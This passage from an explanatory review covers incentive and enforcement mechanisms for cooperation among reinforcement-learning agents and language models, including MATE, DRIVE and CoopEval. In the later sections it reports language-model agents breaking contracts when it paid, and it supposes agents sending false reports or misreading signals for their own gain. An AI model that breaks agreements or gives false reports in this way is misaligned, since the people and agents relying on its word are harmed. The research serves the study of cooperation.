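An agent loses no reward by sending a token, so the exchange creates new reward, unlike a gift. The table compares the rewards that agents learn from under a payment of 2.5 points, a MATE token worth 1, and DRIVE, a newer method.

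| Outcome | Game alone | Payment of 2.5 | MATE, x = 1 | DRIVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 each | 3 each | 5 each | 3 each |
| One exploits the other: exploiter, victim | 5, 0 | 2.5, 2.5 | 4, 1 | 0, 5 |
| Both defect | 1 each | 1 each | 1 each | 1 each |

*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan et al., 2026) calculates how large x, the value of a MATE token, must be for cooperation to earn at least as much as defection. Cooperating with a cooperator earns R + 2x and exploiting one earns T − x, so x must be at least (T − R)/3. Cooperating with a defector earns S + x and defecting earns P, so x must also be at least P − S. In the 5, 3, 1, 0 game these minimums are 2/3 and 1, so a token worth 1 is just enough. The calculation assumes that two defectors exchange no tokens, but the rule doesn't guarantee this, because agents that have come to expect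 1 point can still exchange tokens when they receive it.

Phan and colleagues found that MATE produced cooperation in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma when agents judged their situation by expected future rewards, but agents defected when they compared each reward only with their past average. In Coins with two or four agents, the version based on future rewards outperformed all the alternatives. In Harvest with 12 agents, it kept cooperation high, while other methods improved at first and then declined.

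The researchers also made one agent break the protocol. It either ignored the exchange completely, sent no requests, or ignored the responses to its requests. In Coins with four agents, all three reduced cooperation, and ignoring the exchange completely reduced it the most. The group still did better than ordinary learners. In Harvest, one such agent made no noticeable difference. MATE can therefore tolerate some cheating, although these tests don't show what happens if many agents cheat.

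#### When the payoffs change

A fixed token can become too small when payoffs grow. If every payoff in the 5, 3, 1, 0 game is multiplied by 10, the smallest sufficient token rises from 1 to 10. In *MEDIATE* (2024), agents derive token values from their own reward estimates and agree on an average without revealing their individual values, but the method depends on those estimates being good.

DRIVE, the method that Altmann and colleagues propose, uses reward differences instead of a fixed token. An agent that is doing at least as well as expected reports its latest reward. The other agent subtracts that reward from its own recent average and sends back the difference. The reporting agent adds this difference to its reward, and the other agent subtracts it from its own.

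For example, suppose a player has cooperated successfully nine times and is then exploited, which brings its average reward to 2.7. The exploiter reports 5 and the victim replies −2.3, so the exploiter learns from a reward of 2.7 instead of 5, and the victim from 2.3 instead of 0. The exploiter always ends up with the victim's average, so a first defection earns it only 0.3 points less than cooperating. The penalty grows if it keeps defecting, and approaches the complete swap in the table as the victim's average nears 0.

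The researchers tested four patterns of changing rewards over 4,000 rounds of training. DRIVE maintained cooperation, apart from brief dips when one pattern brought rewards close to zero. MATE with a fixed token maintained cooperation in only one combination of game and pattern, and sometimes did worse than ordinary learning. DRIVE relies on honest reports, so an agent that sends false responses can impose unjustified penalties on others.

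### Comparing mechanisms among language models

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared several ways of sustaining cooperation among six language models. The models played four social dilemmas, including a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and had instructions to maximise their own points. Two of the mechanisms involved binding commitments:

- **Mediation.** Players can let a mediator move for them, knowing in advance what it will do. It might cooperate for everyone if all players delegate, and otherwise defect for those who did. Delegating then works like a promise that binds only if everyone makes it.
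- **Contracts.** Players agree on payments that depend on their moves.

For both mediators and contracts, each model proposed one, and the models voted on which to use. The other mechanisms were repeated play with the same partner, and play with changing partners whose records were available. In one version, the records covered only a partner's own past games. In the other, they also covered the games of its earlier partners.

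In the middle two columns of the table, 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates. "After selection" means after a simulation in which better-scoring models gradually became more common. The last column gives average points in the Prisoner's Dilemma before selection. Mutual cooperation earns 2 points and mutual defection earns 1.

| Mechanism | All four games | After selection | Prisoner's Dilemma |
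|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.84 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.83 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 | 1.77 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | – | 1.41 |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 0.23 | – | 1.36 |
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 | 1.10 |

Contracts did better than mediation mainly because two weaker models, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, often failed to delegate to the mediator. The gap disappeared once selection reduced the share of such models. Repetition also nearly caught up, without any enforcement. Full cooperation is an equilibrium under all these mechanisms if future rounds matter enough, so the differences in the first column reflect how well the models found and played that equilibrium.

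Tewolde and colleagues left out cheap talk because, in theory, defecting remains the better move even when players can send messages. That is reasonable for a study of rational cooperation, but messages alone raised cooperation among the small models that Lorè and colleagues tested. Proposing and voting on a contract is also a form of communication. To separate the effect of communication from that of enforcement, an experiment would need a group that makes the same proposals and holds the same vote without a binding result.

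*CoopEval* also didn't allow models to break a contract. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) did, and found that language-model agents broke contracts when it suited them. Prompts prohibiting violations and incentives from repeated dealings each made violations less common but often reduced the agents' earnings. The study concludes that robust compliance will need real institutional incentives.

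### The price of enforcement

An enforcer must know what the agents agreed to. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) treats a written contract as a solution and compares forms ranging from ordinary language to computer code. Code can settle a dispute automatically, but only if it covers the situation in dispute. *Conditional Recall* (2025) points out that legal contracts are incomplete and costly to enforce, and that mediators may pursue their own interests.

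The enforcer must also be able to control the agents' moves or detect violations. Suppose both players in the 5, 3, 1, 0 game have promised to cooperate, and an inspector catches a broken promise with probability d and fines the player f points. The expected fine, d × f, works like the internal penalty for breaking promises described earlier, so it must be at least 2. If the inspector catches only half of violations, the fine must be at least 4, and someone has to pay for the inspections. *Emergence of Cooperation and Commitment in Optional Prisoner's Dilemma* (2025) finds that the best institution depends on whether the goal is more cooperation or greater social welfare.

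Agents don't need a central enforcer if they can inspect each other's programs, but this has loopholes. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (2023) gives the example of two cars at a junction that agree to obey a signal after checking that they run the same program. A car would still gain by misreading the signal in its own favour, so checking the program may not be enough.

None of the learning experiments above appears to have switched the device off and let training continue. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, agents would probably defect if this were done. Zhu and colleagues' agents had already learned to defect whenever there was no agreement. The policy they use when acting freely learns only from rounds without an agreement, so even thousands of kept agreements would not teach it to cooperate.

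Agents trained with tokens choose to cooperate themselves, so they would at least start out cooperating when the tokens stopped. Altmann and colleagues note that without any exchange their method becomes ordinary learning, and mutual defection is possible again. In the repeated game, cooperation could last if the agents had also learned to retaliate by defecting. But they may have had little reason to learn this while tokens already penalized defection.
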